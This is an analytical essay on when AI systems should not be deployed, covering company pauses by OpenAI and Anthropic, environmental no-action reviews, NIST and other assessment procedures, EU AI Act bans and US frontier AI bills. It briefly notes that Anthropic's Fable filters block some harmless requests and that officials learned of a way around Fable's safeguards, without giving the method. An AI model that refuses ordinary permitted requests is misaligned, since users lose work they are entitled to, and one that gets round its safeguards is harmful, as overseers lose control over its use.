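In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up the launch for a reason other than commercial failure, while its competitors kept releasing models. But it held back only that model, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

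Anthropic restricts its most capable models by releasing the same underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which restricts them less. The company used the same arrangement for version 5.1 in September.

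So Anthropic withholds a set of abilities from the public rather than a model. This has a downside for the company, because the filters in Fable 5.1 also block some harmless requests. The restriction has no fixed end date, though Anthropic has been widening access by expanding the programmes for vetted users and letting anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for security flaws in source code. Design guidance is working well here, and it covers how to release a powerful model so thoroughly that the question of whether to release it hardly comes up.

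On 30 November Anthropic went further and put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to work such as alignment and security.

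Reports differ on what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a halt to the general release of new advanced models, while Ortutay and Nolan describe a delay in training one. The difference matters to anyone worried about automated research, because a company that stops releasing models can still use them to build better ones, whereas a delay in training postpones the better model itself.

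Either way, this is the best evidence so far against a strong reading of Anthropic's argument. The company held back alone, without a law or agreement requiring it to, and without announcing that its rivals had met the conditions in its appendix. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading proves little, particularly when rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption were also circulating, but investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a threat to the company's survival.

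A defender of the argument can say that six weeks is too short to test it, because the argument is about pauses long enough to lose a lead. All the estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are longer than six weeks, so Anthropic could wait that long without an open model catching up, though a closed competitor might be closer.

Amodei doesn't see the delay as a first step towards stopping. He writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes it can be made safe. He adds in brackets that if the company came to believe differently, "we would stop". This is Anthropic's only stopping condition that covers all its work, and Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind.

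He wants legislators to impose the longer waits. Nolan reports that he proposed a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. That is less than a quarter of the time it thinks all developers should wait, which gives a rare figure for how much competition changes what a company will do.

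EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October roadmap in which Anthropic promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. The six weeks, counted from the announcement, end on 11 January. If Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its safeguards by then, and a competitor has released something better, its decision will show how much it is willing to lose by waiting.

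## Assessments that must consider not deploying

Anthropic decides for itself when to consider a pause. An American federal agency that wants to build a highway has less freedom, because the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires it to analyse what would happen if the highway were not built. Procedures like this apply to one proposal at a time and keep rejection possible without banning anything in advance.

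### The no-action alternative

The act applies when a federal agency proposes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Such actions can include funding or permitting someone else's project. The current text, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the responsible official to write a detailed statement covering the foreseeable effects, any resources the action would commit irreversibly, and a reasonable range of alternatives. These must include the *no-action alternative*, which is not going ahead, and the official must analyse any environmental harm it would cause. For decades, agencies had to consider this option mainly because regulations required it, until Congress added it to the act itself in 2023.

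In an invented example, a benefits office decides 10,000 disability claims a year. Its staff take twelve weeks over each claim and wrongly refuse 300 people a year. An AI system would take three weeks and wrongly refuse 400. Reviewers who list only the system's harms will record 400 wrongful refusals. If they also analyse the option of not deploying it, they will subtract the 300 that would happen without it and weigh the 100 extra refusals against 90,000 fewer weeks of waiting in total. They may still reject the system, but they will know that doing so means claimants wait nine weeks longer.

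In 1981 the White House council that oversaw the act told agencies that when they assessed doing nothing, they should include any reaction by others that they could predict. If a company that couldn't build a railway would build a road instead, the agency had to count the extra trucks. This kind of assessment suits the replacement argument, because whoever makes the argument has to show that the rival's move is predictable, and readers can see how much of the result depends on that move.

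Under the same guidance, "no action" could mean continuing a programme that was already running. If the benefits office had used its AI system for five years, keeping it would be the no-action alternative, and reviewers would have to list switching it off as a separate option.

The wording of the agency's purpose affects which alternatives count, since the act covers only those that "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". If the office's purpose is to automate claims, neither doing nothing nor hiring more staff can qualify. If its purpose is to decide claims faster, hiring qualifies but doing nothing still doesn't. Automation, hiring and doing nothing can all qualify only if the purpose is broader, such as deciding claims correctly at a reasonable cost.

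An appeals court ruled on such a case in 1997, in *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers*. The Corps had approved a reservoir in Illinois and defined its purpose as supplying a city and a nearby water district from a single source. It therefore never examined supplying them from separate sources, and the court rejected its analysis.

The 2023 wording, read literally, creates this problem for every proposal, because doing nothing rarely achieves a proposal's purpose. But the no-action alternative also serves as a baseline for comparison, and a narrow purpose interferes less with that role. An official who calls inaction useless must still report the harm that the project and inaction would each cause.

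The official doesn't have to choose the least harmful option. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) notes that the act "does not mandate particular results". An agency can find that taking no action would be better for the environment and go ahead anyway. Even so, the process has improved agencies' decisions in many instances, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

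The requirement is still law in December 2026, but it has become harder to enforce. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference" over these reviews. In January 2026 the council finalized its removal of the government-wide regulations, and several agencies have replaced their own rules with nonbinding guidance, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

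Congress has also acted to speed up permits, with the House voting 249 to 176 for a bill on 1 December (KBFT, *Roll Call*, 2026). The Senate's version would shorten reviews and narrow access to the courts, according to Jones (*Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, 2026). The bill was awaiting the president's signature on 3 December (Sweeney, *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026).

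### NIST's decision on whether to proceed

The closest American equivalent for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which any organisation can use voluntarily. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it in January 2023. It groups the work of managing risk under four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

NIST says that by the end of Map, an organisation should know enough about the system's context and likely effects to make an initial "go/no-go" decision. At the start of Manage, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether "its development or deployment should proceed". NIST also advises organisations to consider workable alternatives that don't use AI, and to halt development and deployment safely while a risk is unacceptable.

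NIST's framework doesn't assume that a system will be deployed, but it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is unacceptable. Two benefits offices could therefore follow it faithfully, using the same figures, and reach opposite decisions about whether to deploy. Checking a system against its *intended* purposes is also too narrow a test, because a system built to track protesters could pass.

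### The Situate AI Guidebook

Kawakami and colleagues wanted to give public agencies more specific questions to discuss before they commit to an AI tool. Four of the 19 agencies they approached took part, along with three community advocacy groups. Over eight months in 2022 and 2023, the researchers held 25 sessions with agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and advocates. Participants first suggested questions without seeing anyone else's, then saw the list so far and could add to it or object.

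Of the 132 questions in the finished guidebook, 52 are about the tool's goals and intended use, 38 about society and law, and 24 about how the agency would run the tool. Only 18 are about data and modelling, the technical work that most toolkits focus on. Several questions could easily end a project. One is what evidence there is that the problem exists. Another is what problems the tool might cause elsewhere if it did its job perfectly. One developer's leaders had wanted a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any, and the developer realised that it would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate.

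In the process that Kawakami and colleagues propose, the agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses topics and invites people to a workshop. Afterwards the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished tasks, and the main counter-arguments with a response to each. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments.

An earlier design required everyone at the workshop to agree on the recommendation before the project could move forward, but the requirement was dropped after participants called it impractical. Requiring consensus could have let a single frontline worker hold up a launch, much as it had let a minority in the EU's expert group delete a prohibition. Dropping it made the guidebook easier to use but removed that possible veto. One frontline worker also thought that some colleagues would find it daunting to raise concerns in a mixed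 meeting and would rather agree on them among themselves first.

It isn't clear whether the guidebook has changed any decision. The agencies planned to try it out, but Kawakami and colleagues' *Situate AI Guidebook* page still offers only a work-in-progress first version, and there seems to be no public account of an agency using it to turn a proposal down. Chappidi and Singh also describe a related interview study by Kawakami's team, which found that pressure from outside organisations was a critical influence on agencies' decisions about AI. A workshop can do little about that pressure if the people applying it don't take part.

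### SPICE and the balloon that never flew

A British climate project shows what can happen when reviewers do delay something. In 2010 the country's research councils began funding SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), which studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Most of the work was in laboratories and on computers, but the engineers also planned a field test. They would fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a hose. They wanted to learn how the balloon and hose would behave in the wind, because a working system would need a balloon about 20 kilometres up.

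At worst the test would have sprayed some water over Norfolk, so a review of only the test's direct risks would have approved it. But the main funder had set up a *stage gate*, a point where a project must satisfy reviewers to continue. In June 2011 an independent panel judged the test against five criteria. The panel accepted that the test was safe and complied with regulations, but wanted more work on explaining the project's purpose, considering how people might later use the technology, and finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

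That September, shortly before the planned flight, the funder postponed the test for six months so the researchers could do this work. More than fifty organisations signed a letter demanding that the government cancel it.

Matthew Watson, who led the project, announced in May 2012 that the test would not go ahead. His reasons were only partly ethical. There were no agreed rules for governing this kind of research, and two people connected with SPICE had applied for a patent on similar technology before the project began, which raised a possible conflict of interest. On the practical side, proper consultation would take so long that the results would arrive too late to help the rest of the project, so another postponement would amount to cancellation. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

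Nobody had concluded that the test was wrong, but as the review went on, the test became less useful and the patent became a problem. A critic could fairly call this refusal by delay. The panel's defenders could reply that it had asked only for things the researchers should have prepared at the start. Either way, if a government ever tries to cool the planet in an emergency, it will know a little less about how to do it without the test's results.

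The panel was right to consider more than the water used in the field test. Researchers run a field test because it may lead to something larger, which is easier to discuss before they have spent years on it. The same reasoning applies to a trial of Meta's Name Tag on fifty consenting employees, which could be perfectly safe but reveal very little about what the product would do to strangers.

### Who has to justify the decision

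In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) apply this kind of staging to AI in public services. They ask whether an institution has the approvals, data, qualified staff, budget and legal basis to use a particular system responsibly. The assessment can result in a "no-go", a limited pilot or wider deployment. Doubts about whether the institution may legally share the data could stop a system altogether, while a shortage of trained operators might only limit it to a pilot.

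The procedures differ in who has to make the case and in what happens when nobody can:

| Procedure | Who has to justify what | What happens if evidence is missing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action analysis in US environmental law | The agency must produce a reasonable analysis, and opponents must persuade a court that it hasn't | If the agency doesn't know whether the effects are significant, it generally writes a shorter assessment first | The agency proposing the action |
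| NIST's framework | The organisation judges the system against its own tolerance for risk | It documents the risks that it can't measure | The organisation's leaders |
| Situate AI Guidebook | Those making a recommendation give reasons and answer counter-arguments | The facilitator notes the gap and the group returns to it | The agency |
| SPICE's stage gate | The researchers must satisfy five criteria | The test waits | The funder, advised by an independent panel |
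| Legara and colleagues' readiness framework | The institution must show that it can use the system responsibly | Some gaps block deployment, and others limit it to a pilot | Whoever the institution has given the authority |

The rule for what to do when evidence is missing probably matters most, because there is never enough evidence about a new system. If the benefits office may launch with questions still open, its managers have little reason to answer them quickly, but if it has to wait, opponents can delay the launch by raising new ones. A sensible rule would depend on how easily the deployer could undo a mistake. The office could try the system on 500 claims, have staff check every refusal, and stop if the results were bad. The developer of an open model can't reverse a release this way, so it has a stronger reason to wait for evidence.

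### Benefits forgone

The people who would gain from a system may never learn that somebody turned it down. A claimant who waits twelve weeks for a decision doesn't know that the system could have cut the wait to three. Reviewers hear more easily from people a system has harmed, so they can underestimate the benefits lost by refusing one, even when they mean to be fair.

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 Americans online. Participants thought of tasks for an AI system like today's chatbots and for a far more capable one, then picked the task they expected AI to change most. They described and rated the harms and benefits of developing that use, and then did the same for *not* developing it. When then asked whether the use should be developed, 83% said yes.

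Participants' ratings of what would happen *without* the AI predicted their verdicts better than their ratings of what would happen with it. They were more likely to support a use if they expected more harm from not developing it, and more likely to oppose it if they expected more benefit from not developing it. The harms they commonly named included wasted time and lost access to help or services, though in 16.6% of answers they said there would be no harm. The benefits they named included less dependence on technology (26.4%), learning skills and knowledge (20.7%) and job security (17.6%).

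Two participants chose AI-assisted transport, and both expected that some people would find it harder to get around without it. One supported developing it because those people would otherwise miss out on greater independence. The other opposed it because human workers would keep their jobs without it. A reviewer who asked only about the technology's harms might not have learned why they disagreed.

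The survey is good evidence that people have reasons about not developing AI and can state them when asked, but weaker evidence that they reach their verdicts because of those reasons. Someone who already likes a use of AI will tend to think that not developing it would be a serious loss. More than half of the people who rejected their chosen use also thought that AI like today's chatbots shouldn't exist at all, compared with about 14% of all participants, so many of them were probably expressing a general attitude toward AI.

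The 83% also needs some caution, because participants were judging uses they had thought of themselves, and people rarely volunteer something like automated benefit refusals. The wording of the final question may also have raised the figure. As Mun and colleagues summarise it, the question reminded participants of the harms of not developing the use, but not of the benefits of not developing it.

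### Status quo bias and delay

Comparing every proposal with the present could favour the present simply because it is familiar. In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* to check for this. Under the test, people who think that a change in one direction would make things worse, and that a change in the opposite direction would too, should explain why things happen to be best as they are.

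The benefits office could adapt this by imagining that it already used the AI system and that someone proposed going back to staff decisions, which would mean nine more weeks of waiting and 100 fewer wrongful refusals. Reviewers who would reject the AI system now and also reject going back may just prefer whatever is already in place. Or they may have a good reason, such as the cost of switching or the loss of experienced staff, but they would have to state it.

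A proper analysis of not deploying can reduce status quo bias because reviewers have to count the 300 people the office already wrongly refuses. The bias is more likely when reviewers assume the current process is harmless and examine only the AI system.

The most common complaint about environmental reviews is delay. Eos' *Plan to End NEPA's Regulatory Reign of Terror Is Finalized* notes that opponents in both parties say the process slows down infrastructure and energy projects unnecessarily. The complaint applies to AI too. In the example, each month that the benefits office spends on its review adds about 7,500 weeks to claimants' total waiting time and saves about eight people from being wrongly refused. Most people would think two more months worthwhile if the reviewers could use them to halve the system's errors, but the delay would be hard to defend if they spent it polishing a report.

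Legara and colleagues describe delays in a large public school system. Within two months, one team built an early model that estimates children's body measurements from photographs, to help identify pupils who might need a referral. Getting approval and access to collect data in more schools then took over six months. Some of that time went on coordination between sites, and any weeks spent just waiting for an office to answer helped nobody. But the team also needed photographs that represented the children it would screen, and a legal basis for sharing their data. Skipping those steps to launch sooner would have made the system worse.

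A short trial can reduce the losses from delay. The National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025) reports one expert's advice to pilot AI in part of an organisation, collect evaluations and staff feedback, and then "adopt, refine, or abandon" it. This works only if the organisation can still practically abandon the AI when the trial ends. It may have retrained its staff and signed a contract by then, so it should decide beforehand what result would lead it to abandon the AI.

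### Reviews that never say no

A more cynical objection is that all this makes no difference, because the organisation that wants a system usually runs the review and then approves the system. The structure of the environmental act gives this some support, since the agency that proposes an action also analyses it and makes the decision. Legara and colleagues' two school projects fit the pattern as well. Both stalled short of wider deployment, but reviewers rejected neither. (The second project, which analyses children's speech for early signs of learning difficulties, had replaced an earlier idea that the team gave up because the data didn't exist. The clearest "no" in either case came from a lack of data.)

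Readiness frameworks are especially open to this objection. Someone who asks whether an institution is *ready* for a system tends to treat each gap as something to fill, and once every gap is filled, the answer is yes. The assessment can finish without anyone asking whether a school should analyse children's speech at all. Legara and colleagues don't claim their framework covers everything, and they intend it to be used alongside others, but an agency that used it alone would mostly be deciding when to deploy.

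A low number of refusals could have several explanations, though. Reviewers may approve whatever they see, managers may drop their worst ideas before a review because they expect a refusal, or reviewers may get bad proposals changed until they are acceptable. An agency can't tell these explanations apart by counting only final decisions. It could record every proposal when someone first makes it, and later note which ones changed, which their sponsors withdrew, and why.

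Recording what the agency had already spent or promised when the review began would also help. If the benefits office has paid for its AI system and announced a launch date, its reviewers can still write an honest analysis of not deploying it, but its managers will read that analysis as an argument for wasting the money.

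## Bans, approval rules and moratoria

Legislators can prohibit a use of AI, require outside approval before release, or order a temporary halt. These measures take the decision away from the organisation instead of trusting it to review its own AI system.

Laws like these also weaken the replacement argument, which depends on another company being free to go ahead if the first one declines. Where a law binds every seller in a market, only a company that breaks the law could take the first one's place.

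### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that are illegal in the EU however carefully a company carries them out. Eight of its ten bans have applied since February 2025. Legislators added two more in July 2026, and these took effect on 2 December, according to Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits the following, in shortened form:

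- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation in such ways
- generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (new)
- generating child sexual abuse material (new)
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
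- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data
- live face recognition, or other remote biometric identification, by police in public places, with exceptions

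A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The conditions still allow a lender to score people on how they repay loans, because repayment history is related to the loan decision. They also allow police to use software to help assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if the police already have objective facts linking that person to it.

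The ban on live face recognition has the longest list of exceptions. A country may pass a law that lets its police use it to find missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The police must consider the effect on everyone's rights and the harm that would follow "if the system were not used". The ban therefore requires a limited no-action analysis, in which not using the system is the default.

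Article 5 bans selling or using these systems in the EU, but not building them. A company could apparently develop software in Berlin that reads employees' emotions and sell it only outside the EU.

There is little enforcement to judge so far. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the enforcement rules for these bans applied only from 2 August 2026, and member states were still choosing their enforcement authorities in May. Four months is too short to tell whether the fines deter companies.

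### What became of the red lines from 2019

The final version of the EU's ethics guidelines omitted Metzinger and Bergmann's red lines, but legislators later addressed most of the same subjects.

| Proposed red line | The law in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Article 5 prohibits it, for companies as well as governments, if the score leads to disproportionate or unrelated bad treatment |
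| Automatic identification of people by their faces | Article 5 prohibits live use by police in public, with exceptions, and the indiscriminate collection of face images |
| AI systems that operate in disguise | Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Research on autonomous weapons | The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes |

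Only citizen scoring was banned in roughly the way the two men wanted. Requiring systems to identify themselves may in practice achieve as much as a ban on disguise, but legislators treated this as a transparency duty, with a maximum fine of 3% of turnover instead of the 7% for banned practices. Defence remains largely a matter for national governments, so the absence of a rule on weapons doesn't show that legislators found such research acceptable.

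The ban on face identification is much narrower than the red line. Meta's Name Tag would fall outside the police ban because its users would be private citizens. The ban on collecting images might not apply either if Meta used photographs that people had posted on its platforms. In Europe, Meta's main obstacle would probably be data protection law, which generally requires explicit consent before a company uses biometric data to identify someone. The ACLU's coalition had argued that nobody could get such consent from every passer-by.

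### A ban with safeguards built in

The new ban on intimate images works differently from the older ones. It mainly targets "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate it, calls it an "outright ban" in the Parliament's *AI Act*.

That description fits an app designed to make fake nude pictures of people without their consent. But general image generators can make such pictures too, and legislators didn't want to ban them all. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore limits the ban on selling these systems to two cases. In one, the provider intends the system to make this material. In the other, people can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to do so without significant technical changes, and the provider has no adequate safeguards, such as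 filters or training the model to refuse.

Under Article 5, a person's explicit consent now makes an intimate image of them lawful, and good safeguards make a general image generator lawful. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the prohibitions, is therefore no longer quite accurate in describing Article 5 as having "no compliance route", meaning that no assessment, document or consent can make a listed practice lawful. The provider of a general tool must again work out how to deploy it, but the law now prohibits deployment if the provider can't make the tool safe enough.

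When a useful system has one terrible use, legislators can make a safeguard against that use a condition of selling the system. This seems a sensible compromise. The older form of ban suits a practice that is harmful even when it works well, such as scoring citizens.

### Emotion recognition in a call centre

Suppose a company employs 400 people to answer customers' calls. A supplier offers software that listens to their voices, detects anger or boredom, and gives supervisors a weekly score for each employee. The company hopes this will reduce complaints, which now run at 500 a month. (The company and its figures are invented.)

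The company might start with a checklist that assumes the software will be deployed and covers accuracy, bias, privacy, transparency and human oversight. In a test, the software mistakes a calm voice for an angry one in 6% of calls by native speakers and 15% of calls by everyone else. The supplier collects more recordings and lowers the second figure to 6%. The company tells its staff about the software, limits how long it keeps the recordings, and lets employees challenge their scores. It can now tick every item. But greater accuracy doesn't change the fact that software judges employees' moods all day, and nobody has considered what that is like for them because the checklist doesn't cover it.

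An assessment with a no-action alternative would start from what happens now. Supervisors listen to five calls a month from each employee, and they also misjudge people's moods, perhaps more often for some accents. The assessors expect the software to reduce monthly complaints from 500 to 440, and they expect spending the same money on coaching to reduce them to 450. Coaching would therefore provide most of the benefit. The remaining choice is between ten fewer complaints a month and sparing 400 people constant monitoring. The assessors could reasonably recommend coaching, a short trial of the software or no change, but the company's managers could still buy the software.

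Article 5 prohibits the company from using the software, regardless of these figures, because it infers employees' emotions at work and reducing complaints is not a medical or safety reason. Legislators weighed the interests in advance for every workplace. In the act's introductory text, they cited employers' power over their staff and doubts about the science of reading emotions.

| | Checklist | Assessment with a no-action alternative | Article 5 |
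|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that depend on accent | Counts them as a fault to repair | Compares them with supervisors' errors | Prohibits the software even without them |
| Constant monitoring of staff | Has no place for it | Counts it | Prohibits the software whatever the amount |
| Fewer complaints | Takes this as the goal | Compares it with what coaching would achieve | Makes no allowance for it |
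| Possible results | Deploy now, or after repairs | Deploy, run a trial, choose coaching, or change nothing | Illegal, or outside the ban |
| Who decides | The product team | The company's managers | Legislators, then regulators and courts |

Article 5 is the only one of the three that could stop a company determined to buy the software, but it is also the easiest to avoid by changing the product. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a call centre breaks the ban if it tracks its employees' emotions, but not if it tracks its customers'. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition in training if the results don't reach the human resources department or affect anyone's career. They apply the ban only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice or face, so software that infers emotions from a written transcript of the call isn't covered.

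The supplier could therefore offer a version that scores employees on their words alone. An employee would be under nearly as much surveillance as before. The checklist would probably pass this version too, and Article 5 would no longer apply, so the assessment would be the only one of the three likely to object. (The AI Act has separate, less absolute rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that monitor workers' performance.)

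Data protection law can also apply to software that the ban doesn't cover. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) for using software that analysed emotion in recordings of customer service calls.

### Laws that leave the conclusion to the company

A list of prohibited uses is less helpful for the most capable general models, because the same model may help one person design a vaccine trial and another make a weapon. Laws on these models mostly concern how risky a model may be and who decides that.

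Under California's SB 53, the developer decides whether to deploy a model. The framework that the law requires must include how the developer reviews its risk assessments when making that decision. But the developer chooses what to promise in the framework, so it can be fined for less if it promises less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as all concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

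The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, contained a comparable prohibition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

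The lost clause would not have required a developer to get anyone's permission. The developer would still have judged its own model first, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court to overrule that judgement. Critics of such clauses reasonably object that nobody can know in advance what a court will find unreasonable. But courts apply that standard to doctors, drivers and manufacturers, and its vagueness gives a company some reason to stay well within the limit. If a court can enforce only a company's published framework, it mostly has to decide whether the company followed that framework.

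The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter on paper. A developer that signs it may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risk to be within limits it set in advance. Otherwise it must take appropriate measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model. The code therefore has an explicit step that can lead to a decision not to proceed. But signing is voluntary, and the developer writes the criteria and is the first to apply them, much as it would under its own safety framework.

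The European Commission, however, can disagree. Since August 2026, under the text in Osborne Clarke's redline, the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to ask for access, including to source code. The Commission may then request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

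Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can stop a general-purpose model, but providers do not need its approval before release. The Commission therefore has to build its case while people are already using the model, which will be too late if the model is open. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept a powerful model to itself, to automate its own research, might argue that the Commission had no authority over it.

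### American proposals for approval

In the United States, several bills would give the government authority over frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main ones on 4 December. None of the three is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

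Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest approval rule. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify the model's safety. Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that social media showed what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, who released an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use would close the kind of gap that the EU's definition leaves. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The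 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

They also identify delay as the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. At their current pace, developers could release several generations of models before the evaluators are in place.

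The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. Its history shows how much the debate over who decides whether to release a model has shifted within a few months. The July version, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), treated mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, complained in a statement that the bill left the decision to release seriously threatening models "in the hands of the developers". In September, ARI and many others sent the Senate a letter (ARI, 2026) asking it to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. The revised bill includes the power to block a model.

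Anthropic has also taken part in this argument, which gives some evidence of how it uses the influence it says commercial success brings. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Hashim advocates strong regulation, and the company may still revise a discussion draft. But if he is right about the draft, it counts against the view that a careful company at the frontier will use its position to help everyone hold back.

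All three bills cover frontier models and mainly address the most serious risks, so they would hardly apply to a product such as Name Tag, and neither would the companies' own safety frameworks.

### Temporary halts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. A country that joins must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, a requirement often called the moratorium clause.

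The clause requires a government to consider stopping, much like a no-action alternative for a whole country, but it doesn't require the government to stop. A government could assess the need for a halt, find none, and comply in full. The treaty also lets governments leave out activities that protect national security, where some of the most intrusive uses are likely to be.

A moratorium with an expiry date can end without anyone having to show that the technology has become acceptable. This happened in California, which stopped its police from using face recognition on body cameras for three years from January 2020. The law expired in January 2023 and legislators didn't renew it. A legislature that wants a technology's sponsors to make their case can write the law so that the halt continues until legislators vote to end it.

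One halt in 2026 came without any such law. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

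For those 18 days, a government stopped a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can halt a widely used AI system, at least when the system runs on its owner's computers.

The order halting Fable was not a good model for how to stop an AI system. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the method used to find a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. This marginal risk argument is fair if the facts were as Anthropic described, because the order left those other models running. The legal basis was also a poor fit. In a statement from his office, Representative Ted Lieu, who wants to require a guaranteed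 way to shut AI systems down, says that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". An executive order had just set up federal reviews of frontier models, but these were voluntary, according to Roll Call.

Anthropic also objected that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A standard that every model fails does not help distinguish safer models from more dangerous ones. But someone who thinks that no developer has yet made its models safe enough would accept a general halt, so the objection can persuade only people who have already ruled one out. Anthropic did agree that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

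### Moving abroad

Companies often warn that strict laws will drive them elsewhere. In 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. The EU's AI Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell there, so a company can't escape the bans in Article 5 by moving its office to London.

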